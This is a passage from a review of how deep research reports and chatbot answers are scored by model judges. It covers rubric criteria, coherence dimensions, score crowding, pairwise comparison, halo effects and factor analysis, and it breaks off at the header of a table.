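These results are mixed partly because "presentation" can include several different things. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated some of them in *DEER*. With the help of experts, they divided report quality into seven criteria and 25 sub-criteria. A model judge scores 101 detailed items from 1 to 10, using a specialist's notes on what each report should contain. A separate program scores the two criteria that concern the use of outside sources by comparing the report's claims with the pages it cites.

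Han and colleagues tested five deep research systems on 50 tasks. Format and style separated the systems least, with scores from 7.05 to 7.51. Structural coherence scores ranged from 5.12 to 6.53, a span of 1.41, compared with 0.82 for analytical soundness.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among four commercial systems scored from 0 to 4. Scores for clarity of language differed by at most 0.17 points, compared with 0.42 for insight, 0.45 for coherence and 0.64 for comprehensiveness. Perplexity's reports were the shortest, at about 1,200 tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word on average), and scored best on coherence and worst on comprehensiveness. Gemini's were the longest, at about 9,200 tokens, and scored worst on coherence. Coherence may continue to separate systems partly because long reports are harder to keep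 coherent.

These gaps are small compared with the judge's errors, as its quality scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points per report. Averaging over 100 reports removes much of the random error, but not any tendency to favour a particular system. The clarity result is still useful because DEER, by a different team with a different judge and criteria, also found that surface language varied least.

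The two studies therefore support Zhang and colleagues' claim about linguistic standardization better than their claim about logical coherence. Neither study measures linguistic standardization exactly, since Fan and colleagues' clarity criterion includes tone and repetition as well as correct language, and DEER's format and style criterion goes beyond grammar.

Form also matters when the system has to deliver a usable file. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tested three systems on 70 management-consulting tasks whose source files contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicted the main text. Former consultants graded the reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. The table below gives the share of reports that scored at least 2. Its last two columns are calculated from the published results.

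| Criterion | o3-deep-research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Span of pass rates, points | Span of average grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 58.6% | 32.9% | 62.9% | 30 | 0.44 |
| Execution precision | 47.1% | 30.0% | 51.4% | 21 | 0.36 |
| Analytical rigour | 67.1% | 52.9% | 70.0% | 17 | 0.20 |
| Relevance and focus | 84.3% | 72.9% | 70.0% | 14 | 0.48 |
| Format and deliverability | 77.1% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 14 | 0.46 |

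As expected, the systems' pass rates differ most on data integrity (whether the data are accurate) and execution precision (whether calculations are performed correctly), and least on format and relevance. By a rough calculation, with 70 reports per system, two equally good systems could differ by about 16 points through chance alone. Only the gaps for data integrity and execution precision clearly exceed this.

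The average grades suggest almost the opposite. Relevance and format have the widest spans, and analytical rigour has by far the narrowest. An average distinguishes a 0 from a 1, whereas a pass rate counts both as failures. Gemini received a 0 for format on 16 reports, Claude on 11 and o3 on 7. A system that writes well can still fail on format if it has to create the file itself. Several of Gemini's reports contained the same coding mistake in the instructions for building a Word document.

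Format was also the only weak criterion in some otherwise good reports. Asthana and colleagues looked at 12 reports that passed at least 80% of the factual checks for their task and scored below 2 on exactly one of the five criteria. That criterion was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Reports that were weak on analytical rigour or relevance had other problems as well. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, so small differences between its results deserve little weight.

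### Substance that does not separate

A criterion can concern substance and be hard for every system without helping to rank them. In DEER, the five deep research systems had their lowest scores on request fulfilment, but those scores ranged only from 4.22 to 4.79, a span slightly wider than that of format and style. Han and colleagues identify scope as an especially weak sub-criterion because reports often failed to state what they covered, left out and assumed.

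Sharma and colleagues report that implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45–50% of all failures in ResearchRubrics, and communication for less than 20%. These are shares of each report's failed items, so a category with many items can have a large share even if systems fail its items no more often than others. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories. All three systems tested showed the same broad pattern, so the figures show what the systems had in common more than how they differed.

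How well criteria about sources separate systems depends on whether every system can search the web. Across all 16 configurations in DEER, information integrity scores ranged from 1.07 to 6.97, a far wider span than for any writing criterion. Much of this gap comes from including models that wrote from memory and had no sources to cite. Among the five deep research systems, information integrity spanned 1.07 points, while information sufficiency, which covers the amount and range of evidence, spanned 2.24, more than any other criterion.

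The version of a system whose claims have much weaker support can even score higher on the writing criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.11 for format and style and 2.30 for information integrity when it wrote without searching. Its deep research version scored 7.41 and 5.90. Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in diverse outside material can blur a report's argument.

A completeness score can also hide differences between systems, because a report may cover many topics thinly or a few in detail. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured breadth across the main lines of research separately from depth along chains of related facts, and found that 16 systems had different strengths on the two measures. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a report with 80% breadth and 45% depth would get 60%, the same as one with 60% on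 both.

A strict pass mark can also hide differences that a finer score reveals. Asthana and colleagues accepted a report only if it averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on the five criteria, had no zeros and passed at least 80% of the factual checks. The acceptance rates were too close to separate the systems, at 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for both Gemini and Claude. The pass mark was so high that all three systems failed on 45 of the 70 tasks. A combined score from 0 to 100, based on the same grades and checks, gave o3 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5, and the difference between o3 and Claude was statistically significant.

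## Have the systems mastered the criterion, or is the measure too blunt?

The equal scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for logical coherence could mean that every model wrote coherent reports or that the judge missed the incoherent ones. To find out which, evaluators have to change something, such as the rubric or the judge, and see whether the systems still score equally.

### Five explanations for equal scores

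Equal high scores have at least five possible causes, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| All the systems meet the standard | Scores stay level with a finer rubric, a better judge and harder tasks, and experts find few faults |
| The scale has too few usable steps at the top | The judge scores two reports the same but consistently prefers one when it sees them side by side |
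| The definition is vague | Judges disagree about the same reports, and a more precise rubric brings the judges together and moves the systems apart |
| The judge overlooks faults or mentally repairs them | Damaging a report barely lowers its score |
| The tasks are too easy to expose faults | The same judge and rubric separate the systems on harder or longer tasks |

Systems may meet the standard because of their training or because the prompt includes an instruction to meet it, as T2R-bench's prompt did for coherence. If the instruction is the cause, gaps between systems should reappear when it is removed.

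More than one explanation can be true at once, which makes a failed fix hard to interpret. If the definition is vague and the judge also misses most faults, sharpening the definition alone might leave the scores as close together as before, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the systems had mastered the criterion.

### Taking coherence apart

The most detailed evidence on coherence comes from deep research reports. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) divides logical quality into eight dimensions: three for a report's organisation, two for the flow from one idea to the next and three for the support for its conclusions. Four models wrote reports on questions from existing benchmarks and from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Zhihu. For each pair of reports on the same question, another model wrote a rubric that listed, for every dimension, a question to settle,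 passages to check and examples of good and bad work. Three trained experts then picked the better report or declared a tie, and the majority decided.

To test the rubrics, Zhao and colleagues had three experts compare 200 pairs with no rubric, with general definitions of the eight dimensions, and with the specific rubrics. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

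Here *P* is how often two experts gave the same label, and *P*ₑ is how often they would have if they had chosen labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the overall choice between reports, kappa was 0.37 without a rubric, 0.67 with the general rubric and 0.71 with the specific one. The table below gives kappa for each dimension.

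| Dimension | What the experts compare | General rubric | Specific rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation** | | | |
| Task alignment | Whether the report takes a clear position that answers the question | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Whether each section contributes to the argument | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Whether definitions, assumptions and figures are compatible | 0.35 | 0.42 |
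| **Flow** | | | |
| Concept introduction | Whether the report prepares the reader for new ideas | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Local coherence | Whether each passage leads to the next | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| **Support** | | | |
| Evidence | Whether major claims have specific, relevant evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Warrants | Whether the report explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers | Whether the report states limits, uncertainty and alternatives | 0.67 | 0.74 |

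These results support the idea that an undefined criterion can hide differences between reports. If one expert rewards tidy sections and another rewards well-supported claims, a tidy report with weak support and a messy one with strong support can get the same average score.

Most of the improvement came from having definitions at all. The further rise from 0.67 to 0.71 is small for 200 pairs, although agreement rose on seven of the eight dimensions and fell on none. The rise in kappa also somewhat overstates the benefit, because the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 53% to 37% while the share of matching labels rose from 70% to 82%. If chance agreement had stayed at 53%, kappa would have reached about 0.61.

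Higher agreement doesn't prove that the experts judged logic better. A model wrote the specific rubrics after seeing both reports, and the rubrics directed the experts to particular parts of them, so the experts may have agreed partly because they read the same passages. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that a shared rubric can inflate agreement between model judges, and that judges can agree because they reward the same surface features.

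Experts still agreed least on internal consistency. An expert has to remember a figure from one section to notice that it contradicts another much later. Contradictions may also be rare. Most pairs would then tie on this dimension, and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates.

Zhao and colleagues then compared reports by 16 models using LogicJudge, a model they had trained for the purpose. It picked the same winner as the experts, whichever report came first, for 73% to 75% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did relatively well on organisation and flow, and o3 and GPT-5 on support. A single coherence score can conceal such differences, because a system that earns 9 for organisation and 7 for support has the same average as one that earns the reverse.

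The published win rates exclude ties, so they don't show how often the models performed equally. If two models tied on 90 of 100 reports and one won eight of the other ten, its win rate would be 80%. LogicJudge can label a pair "both good" or "both bad" on each dimension. Counts of those labels would help distinguish mastery from shared failure, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

### Faults that judges miss or repair

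A report can read smoothly and still be illogical. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a report on China's social classes gives the number of households in each class. Each figure looks plausible, but even without the top class they add up to about 106% of all households. Another report, on whether to leave a job for a PhD at Princeton, describes the financial risks, then introduces the career benefits with "therefore", but never weighs the two against each other.

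When Zhao and colleagues planted logical faults in reports, some judges detected them much more reliably than others. The judges also often preferred a wordier version of the same argument. The reasoning model o3 was notably weak at penalising missing explanations and abrupt jumps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 filled in the gaps on its own, although they did not test this directly.

Judges of formal reasoning make a similar mistake. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that drew a conclusion from two facts without stating the rule that connected them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from solutions to school mathematics problems. Four small models judged the altered solutions and still accepted between 78% and 99% of them. The largest accepted 95%, although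 it rejected 29% of solutions that contained an invented fact.

Madiraju points out that accepting these solutions is defensible. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing step. For reports, the rubric has to specify whether an unstated step is a fault. If the criterion requires a report to show its reasoning, a judge that fills in a missing step credits the report with reasoning the judge did.

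Contradictions are easier to define, but a judge can still miss them. According to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o caught about 79% of documents with one self-contradictory sentence and wrongly flagged about 30% of consistent documents. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

A stronger judge can't find a fault that is invisible in the material it receives. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the strongest of three judges did worse at checking claims without their source than a mid-tier judge did with it. Seeing the source helped only a little for some kinds of text, including dialogue. Even so, a more capable judge is unlikely to make up for the missing source table in T2R-bench.

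### Too few usable steps

Du and colleagues saw uniformly high scores when judges read one report at a time, and the same happens with shorter answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored pairs of answers in which one had been labelled as better. On a scale from 1 to 10, the better answers usually scored above 8, but two of the judges gave even the worse ones an average between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the better answer a higher score in only half of the pairs. The paper attributes this to most answers looking strong in isolation.

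The different scores a judge does use may not all mark different levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4's scores on a ten-point scale matched only three levels of human-rated quality, with scores from 6 to 10 forming a single level. If a judge of reports behaves the same way, a gap between 8 and 9 may not reflect any difference in quality.

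Some of this crowding comes from the choice of judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used much of the 1-to-10 scale, while two from the Qwen3 family gave most solutions scores close to 10.

Adding more numbers to the scale may not help. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, which T2R-bench uses. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the result reflects the scale's range more than the number of available scores. The choice of scale mattered most for subjective, open-ended writing. Stronger judges may be less sensitive to the scale. *Same Judgement, Different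 Scores* (2026) compared a 1–5 scale with an unusual one from 0.74 to 1.48 and found that larger models' judgments generally shifted less.

Clear descriptions and reference answers may do more to separate systems than the numbers on the scale. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) scored answers to the same questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, in two ways. With a generic 0–5 rubric, differences between systems accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores. With MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for some questions, they accounted for 8.4%. Anand changed all three together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

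The scale can also limit human judges. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that plan classroom activities. The model judge gave every system nearly full marks on several criteria, and teachers' numerical ratings were inconclusive too. The teachers' written comments distinguished the systems more clearly, so replacing the model with people on the same scale would not have been enough.

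### Systems that are close together

Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it ranks systems in roughly the same order as people do. That is easy when some of the systems are much better than others. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the systems are closer in quality. They compared rankings from eight automatic evaluations with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1, when two rankings order every pair of systems oppositely, to 1, when they order every pair the same way.

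The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a widely used evaluation, had a tau of 0.87 across all systems but only 0.20 for systems within two points of each other on its scale. Ignoring ties, this means it agreed with people on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of the close ones. Guessing would give 50%. Recent papers also typically reported improvements of two points on AlpacaEval.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, because systems with similar scores may really be similar, and the human votes rank them less reliably. The study used Chatbot Arena's rankings from May 2024 and concerned the overall quality of chatbot answers, so its figures may not apply to current judges or to long reports. Still, a high correlation across a wide range of systems is weak evidence that a judge can rank the top ones, so when the top systems tie on coherence, the judge may be unable to tell them apart.

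Model judges also seem weaker on narrow criteria than on overall quality. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers that used both human and model judges, of which 254 compared the two, and looked at 70 papers in detail. The median correlation between human and model scores was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between studies.

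The low correlations could mean that model judges assess fluency poorly, but they could also occur because the systems that wrote the texts have mastered it. If almost every text deserves a 9 or 10 for fluency, small scoring errors by the people or the model are enough to change the ranking, even if both would easily recognise a badly written text. Distinguishing these explanations would require a sample that includes some clearly less fluent texts.

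### Comparing reports side by side

To test pairwise comparison, Anand had four judges compare chatbot answers with a fixed rival answer, with each pair shown in both orders. Differences between systems accounted for 36% of the variation in results, far more than when answers were scored separately. The test covered only 11 systems, some of them old and weak. Without the models from 2023, the figure fell to between 17% and 20%, which was still high.

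*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies comparison to deep research reports, with a benchmark of 40 tasks and reports from nine systems. The judge scores each report separately from 1 to 5 on requirements such as coverage, but compares two reports on reasoning, synthesis and most aspects of readability. It compares every pair in both orders.

To test whether this method detects changes in quality, Wu and colleagues revised 40 reports to make them better, worse, or different but equal in quality. People confirmed that each revision had the intended effect. The method correctly identified the revision as better, worse or equivalent in 21 of the 25 judgments about readability. The same judge model got only 6 right when it scored each report separately, fewer than the eight or so expected from guessing among three options. The scale for those separate scores had written descriptions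 of its points, so anchoring the scale was not enough to solve the problem here.

The contrast is less clear elsewhere. For evidence, separate scores were right 9 times out of 18 and the combined method 8 times. Wu and colleagues also chose each method's cut-off between "equivalent" and "changed" using the same revisions on which they tested it, which could make both methods look more accurate than they are.

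In CompareDR, readability scores for the nine systems ranged from 12 to 75 out of 100, about as wide as the range for reasoning. On the full DeepResearch Bench leaderboard, readability varied least. The systems in CompareDR may not differ hugely in readability, because a comparison score reflects how a system is expected to do against the others, and a system that is slightly better every time can get a much higher score. The judge scored responsiveness only separately, and those scores ranged from 70 to 94.

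Comparison can also create differences that readers don't see. A reviewer who compared 80 pairs of reports called seven of them ties, but CompareDR's method picked a winner in all seven. It agreed with the reviewer on 69 of the 80 pairs, only two more than a judge that read both reports in full. The order of the reports also matters. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. In a small pilot by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its readability verdict 20 times when the order changed, each time choosing whichever report came first. Running both orders exposes this bias, but the judge may still favour something irrelevant, such as length.

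### Harder and longer tasks

If the tasks are too easy, even a better rubric or judge won't separate the systems. Asking for longer texts is one way to make coherence harder, because they contain more statements that can contradict one another. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in generated stories increased roughly in proportion to length. Length correlated much more strongly with the number of errors for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). Short stories would give evaluators much less chance to see how the two models differ.

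Longer tasks don't always separate the systems. *ConWriter* (2026) notes that the number of errors per word doesn't always rise with length, since a few mistakes can be spread over a long and mostly coherent story. The judge also has more text to read and may miss more errors. If the systems choose their own lengths, the one that writes least may look the most coherent because it attempted less. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking every system for a similar length and counting faults as well as giving an overall score.

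Evaluators can also choose tasks on which systems have already been shown to differ. Anand used a separate judge to find such questions. Differences between systems then accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores, compared with less than 5% on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. But they accounted for 19.2% on a third public set, Arena-Hard, without this selection. A question can also separate systems for reasons unrelated to the criterion, such as obscure subject knowledge, so evaluators still need to check what makes it difficult.

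### What mastery would look like

High scores are evidence of mastery only if the judge gives lower scores to worse work. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judges gave closely bunched scores to reference translations and summaries. When a subset of the judges scored real system outputs instead, each judge's average fell and its scores spread out, so the bunching came largely from the quality of the references. The judges could detect the larger differences in quality, but they could still have missed smaller ones.

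To show convincingly that the systems have mastered coherence, a study would need three results. The judge would have to lower its scores for broken arguments and contradictory figures. The systems would have to score about the same on separate dimensions such as organisation and support, including on long and difficult tasks. Experts who didn't know which system wrote which report would have to find no consistent winner and judge most reports good. The study would also need enough comparisons, because a small one can easily miss a useful difference. Even if 100 independent comparisons without ties split evenly, the true preference could still be about 60 to 40.

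Current evidence on deep research reports doesn't meet this standard. Systems differ in their logical strengths, experts find serious faults in fluent reports, and judges miss some of those faults. For these reports, equal coherence scores are more likely to reflect a blunt measure than mastery. This evidence doesn't prove that the models in T2R-bench differed in coherence, because that benchmark used different tasks and older models, but it makes equal scores a poor reason to assume the models were equally coherent.

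The case for mastery is much stronger for grammar. Yang and colleagues found that researchers now use fluency less often to evaluate dialogue and summaries, and they suggest that better language models explain the decline in dialogue. Judges also seem able to notice ordinary mistakes. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, models' judgments of ordinary sentences correlated with the correct answers at 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If such a judge finds almost no errors in any system's reports, the simplest explanation is that the reports contain few ordinary errors.

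Grammar scores are less reliable for finer distinctions. The same models did little better than chance on sentences that linguists had chosen to fool them, and they tended to accept errors as correct. But judges were too harsh on essays by people learning English. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Gemini matched the human grammar score exactly on 19% of the essays, and three other judges did so on less than 4%. Across the essay criteria, nearly all of the judges' errors were scores that were too low.

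Scores from model judges are therefore evidence that systems avoid ordinary grammatical mistakes, but not that they all write equally well in every respect. For a bilingual benchmark such as T2R-bench, native speakers could check a sample of reports in each language for the subtle errors that model judges tend to accept.

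## Do different criteria measure different things?

Suppose a benchmark scores reports on five criteria, and system A beats system B on all five by more than noise. If the judge formed a good impression of A's reports early on and scored every criterion to match, the five results all reflect that impression and aren't separate pieces of evidence that A is better. Four of the criteria then add almost nothing to the ranking, even though each one separates the systems.

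The usual sign of such repetition is a high *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Researchers can calculate it across individual reports or across systems' average scores. Averages over hundreds of tasks contain much less noise than single scores, so two criteria often correlate more strongly across systems than across reports.

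### Why scores rise and fall together

In the *halo effect*, a judge's general impression of a report affects the scores it gives on separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this in human ratings in 1920. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in model judges, which tend to give a response similar scores on different criteria even when it is objectively weaker on some. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that model judges often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. This weakens *discriminant validity*, the degree to which measures of different qualities give different results.

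Criteria can also overlap by definition. For ADR-Bench, a Chinese benchmark described in StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), trained evaluators compare pairs of research reports on completeness, depth, fit with the user's needs, and readability. Fit includes the accuracy of key figures, and depth includes specific data and evidence, so a report with one wrong figure could reasonably lose points on both. StepFun acknowledges that evaluators can't fully separate the four criteria and tells them to consider only one at a time. It also advises against putting overlapping items in its checklists, such as citing the legal basis and citing the relevant laws, because a report that does one has usually done the other.

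Scores on different criteria may also rise together because a report really is good in several ways. A system that has researched a topic thoroughly has more to cover and analyse, so its reports would score higher on both completeness and depth even with a perfect judge.

### How much five criteria can add

*Factor analysis* is a way to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. If students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and statistics, a single factor for mathematical ability might explain most of the pattern. Each score has a *loading*, which measures how strongly it is related to the factor. If the criteria all have high loadings on one factor, they mostly vary together, but the analysis doesn't show whether that factor is real quality, the judge's general impression or something else, such as length.

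The overlap can also be expressed as an effective number of criteria. Averaging *k* independent scores with equal variance divides the variance by *k*. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* times that of one score. This is the same variance as the average of *n* independent scores, where

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Five criteria that all correlate with one another at 0.93 carry about as much independent information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.93), or 1.06, uncorrelated criteria. With a correlation of 0.5 they would carry as much as 1.67, and with no correlation the full five.

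The formula assumes that the criteria have equal weight, equally spread scores and a roughly linear relationship. It also treats the correlation between them as fixed, but that correlation depends on which systems are compared. Suppose general quality has a standard deviation of 4 points across all systems, and each criterion adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The criteria then correlate at 16/17, or 0.94. Among the leading systems, general quality might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the correlation would fall to 0.5. Criteria that look redundant across a wide range of systems can therefore still help distinguish the best ones.

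A low correlation doesn't guarantee independent information either. If two criteria measure the same quality but half the variance in each score is random error, they will correlate at only 0.5. For five such criteria, the formula would again give 1.67 effective criteria, although the judge measured only one quality.

Zhang and colleagues published only the average of T2R-bench's five criteria, so nobody can calculate how many effective criteria it contains.

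### One signal on Arena-Hard Auto

The most direct evidence of overlap comes from chatbot answers. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Each judge compared answers with those from a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, the judge chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion mattered for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

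For most criteria, the correlations were above 0.93. These are rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on each criterion, so the figure of 1.06 effective criteria is only a rough guide. The models also ranged widely in quality, from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M is likely to lose on almost any criterion, so the result is little evidence of how the criteria would relate among models of similar quality.

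The instructions may have raised the correlations too. They told the judge that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and they counted following style instructions as part of correctness. The instructions also told the judge not to mix criteria, but a judge that followed these definitions could still give related scores.

Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the verdicts on the criteria, a property they call *schematic adherence*. They converted the verdicts to numbers and fitted an equation that predicts the overall score *o* from the criterion scores *f*₁ to *f*₅:

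*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*₅*f*₅ + *ε*

Each *β* after the first is the weight the judge appears to give a criterion, and *ε* is the part of the verdict the equation can't predict. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case a criterion matters more when another score is high. The better version gives *R*², the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the criteria explain. The table below shows the share left unexplained.

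| Judge | Without explaining its decisions | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

The figure of over 90% therefore comes from one judge in its worst configuration. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, identify that judge as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on the full model's output. When it ran without explanations, the researchers also could not extract 13% to 21% of its criterion verdicts and recorded them as ties, which would weaken any link between these verdicts and its overall ones.

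Some of the unexplained variance may also arise because the instructions asked judges to weight the criteria differently for each question, while the equation uses the same weights throughout. Suppose a judge decided half the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style. If the two scores were unrelated, the equation would explain only half the variance, even though every overall verdict followed exactly from a criterion. Varying weights could account for part of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but they are a less plausible explanation for almost all of DeepSeek's.

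The criteria agree closely with one another but predict the overall verdict poorly. Both results can hold because the correlations compare rankings of whole models, while the equation predicts verdicts on individual answers. A judge can be erratic on single answers and still put the models in the same order on every criterion once the errors average out.

### Systems that are good at many things

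Strong correlations also appear where a halo effect can't explain them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six areas of creativity and found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. Judges scored some of the tests and fixed formulas scored others. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, they found a single factor in each. A general impression of a model can't affect a formula's score, so at least some of the shared variation must come from the models or the tests.

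*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance. Each benchmark has its own tasks and scoring, so an impression formed on one can't influence the scores on another. Both studies compare performance on different tasks, and neither shows how strongly the criteria for a single report should correlate.

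Human ratings of different criteria can correlate as strongly as those of model judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a correlation of 0.94 between human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies. The human raters may also have had a halo effect, or correct replies may be more helpful.

Results for research reports suggest that the criteria don't all measure the same thing. In the LongCat comparison, one system led on the writing criteria and another on the analytical ones. In Fan and colleagues' test, Perplexity came first on coherence but last on comprehensiveness. Such reversals would be unlikely if every score reflected only a general impression of the report, although that impression could still make the differences between criteria smaller than they should be.

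### An audit of essay scoring

Researchers studying a halo effect have to separate it from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026) tried to do this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. The study was *preregistered*, meaning its hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. It used 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection. Twelve model judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays, and eleven of them scored the English ones after a provider withdrew access to the twelfth. Each judge scored every essay at least three times.

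The ENEM rubric has five competencies, each worth up to 200 points, and the judges scored all five in one response. For individual judges, the average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. By the formula above, the five competencies carried as much information as 1.7 to 1.2 independent ones. The human scores had an average correlation of 0.64, equivalent to 1.4 independent competencies. Sunkavalli does not treat these raw correlations as evidence of a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on several competencies at once.

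The study instead used a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay and the habits of the rater:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of a score at level *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level below. The essay's quality is *θ*, the judge's severity is *α*, and the difficulty of the competency is *δ*. The term *ρ* accounts for differences between repeated runs, and *τ*ₖ accounts for some levels being harder to reach than others.

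A *residual* is the actual score minus the expected score. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 points on each competency, but the judge gives 160 for both grammar and argument. Both residuals are 40. If a judge's residuals on different competencies tend to rise and fall together across many essays, something about how the judge evaluates each essay is affecting several scores at once. The study measures this *residual halo* as the average correlation between these residuals.

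The Portuguese collection doesn't identify individual raters, so the planned comparison was between the judges' residual halo on the Portuguese essays and that of trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The judges averaged 0.264 and the humans 0.148. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the planned threshold of 0.10, which suggested that the judges had a stronger halo effect. But the two groups had scored essays in different languages with different rubrics.

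Sunkavalli then had the eleven remaining judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores for each set. The comparison reversed, as the table below shows.

| Comparison | Residual halo, model judges | Residual halo, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: different essays and rubrics | 0.15–0.49 (mean 0.264) | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
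| Same essays and rubric, set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and rubric, set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Adding eleven model judges to the analysis raised the human raters' residual halo from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though the human scores were unchanged. This is probably because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from the scores the essay receives. With only the two human raters, it treats an opinion they share as the essay's quality. With the judges added, the judges' opinions dominate the estimate. A human who likes an essay more than the judges do then appears to score it too highly on every trait, which looks like a halo effect even if the human is right.

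The second comparison is fairer than the first because the model judges and the people scored the same essays, but it doesn't prove that the judges have a weaker halo effect. It was also exploratory, since Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the result of the planned analysis. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence of a stronger halo effect in the judges and leaves the question open.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

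Judging each criterion in a separate request should reduce the halo effect, because the judge can't see the scores it has already given. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Some remaining correlation is expected because a judge still reads the whole essay each time, and the same overall impression can affect every score.

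Lower correlations matter for ranking only if they change the verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two methods on 5,003 verdicts about essays, chatbot replies and other texts with human ratings. Three model judges received the same criteria, first one at a time and then as a whole rubric. The study also repeated about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to measure how often verdicts change when the request stays the same. The table below compares the methods on that repeated sample, with the first column calculated from the published agreement rates.

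| Judge | Verdicts that differ between methods | Verdicts that differ on a rerun | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
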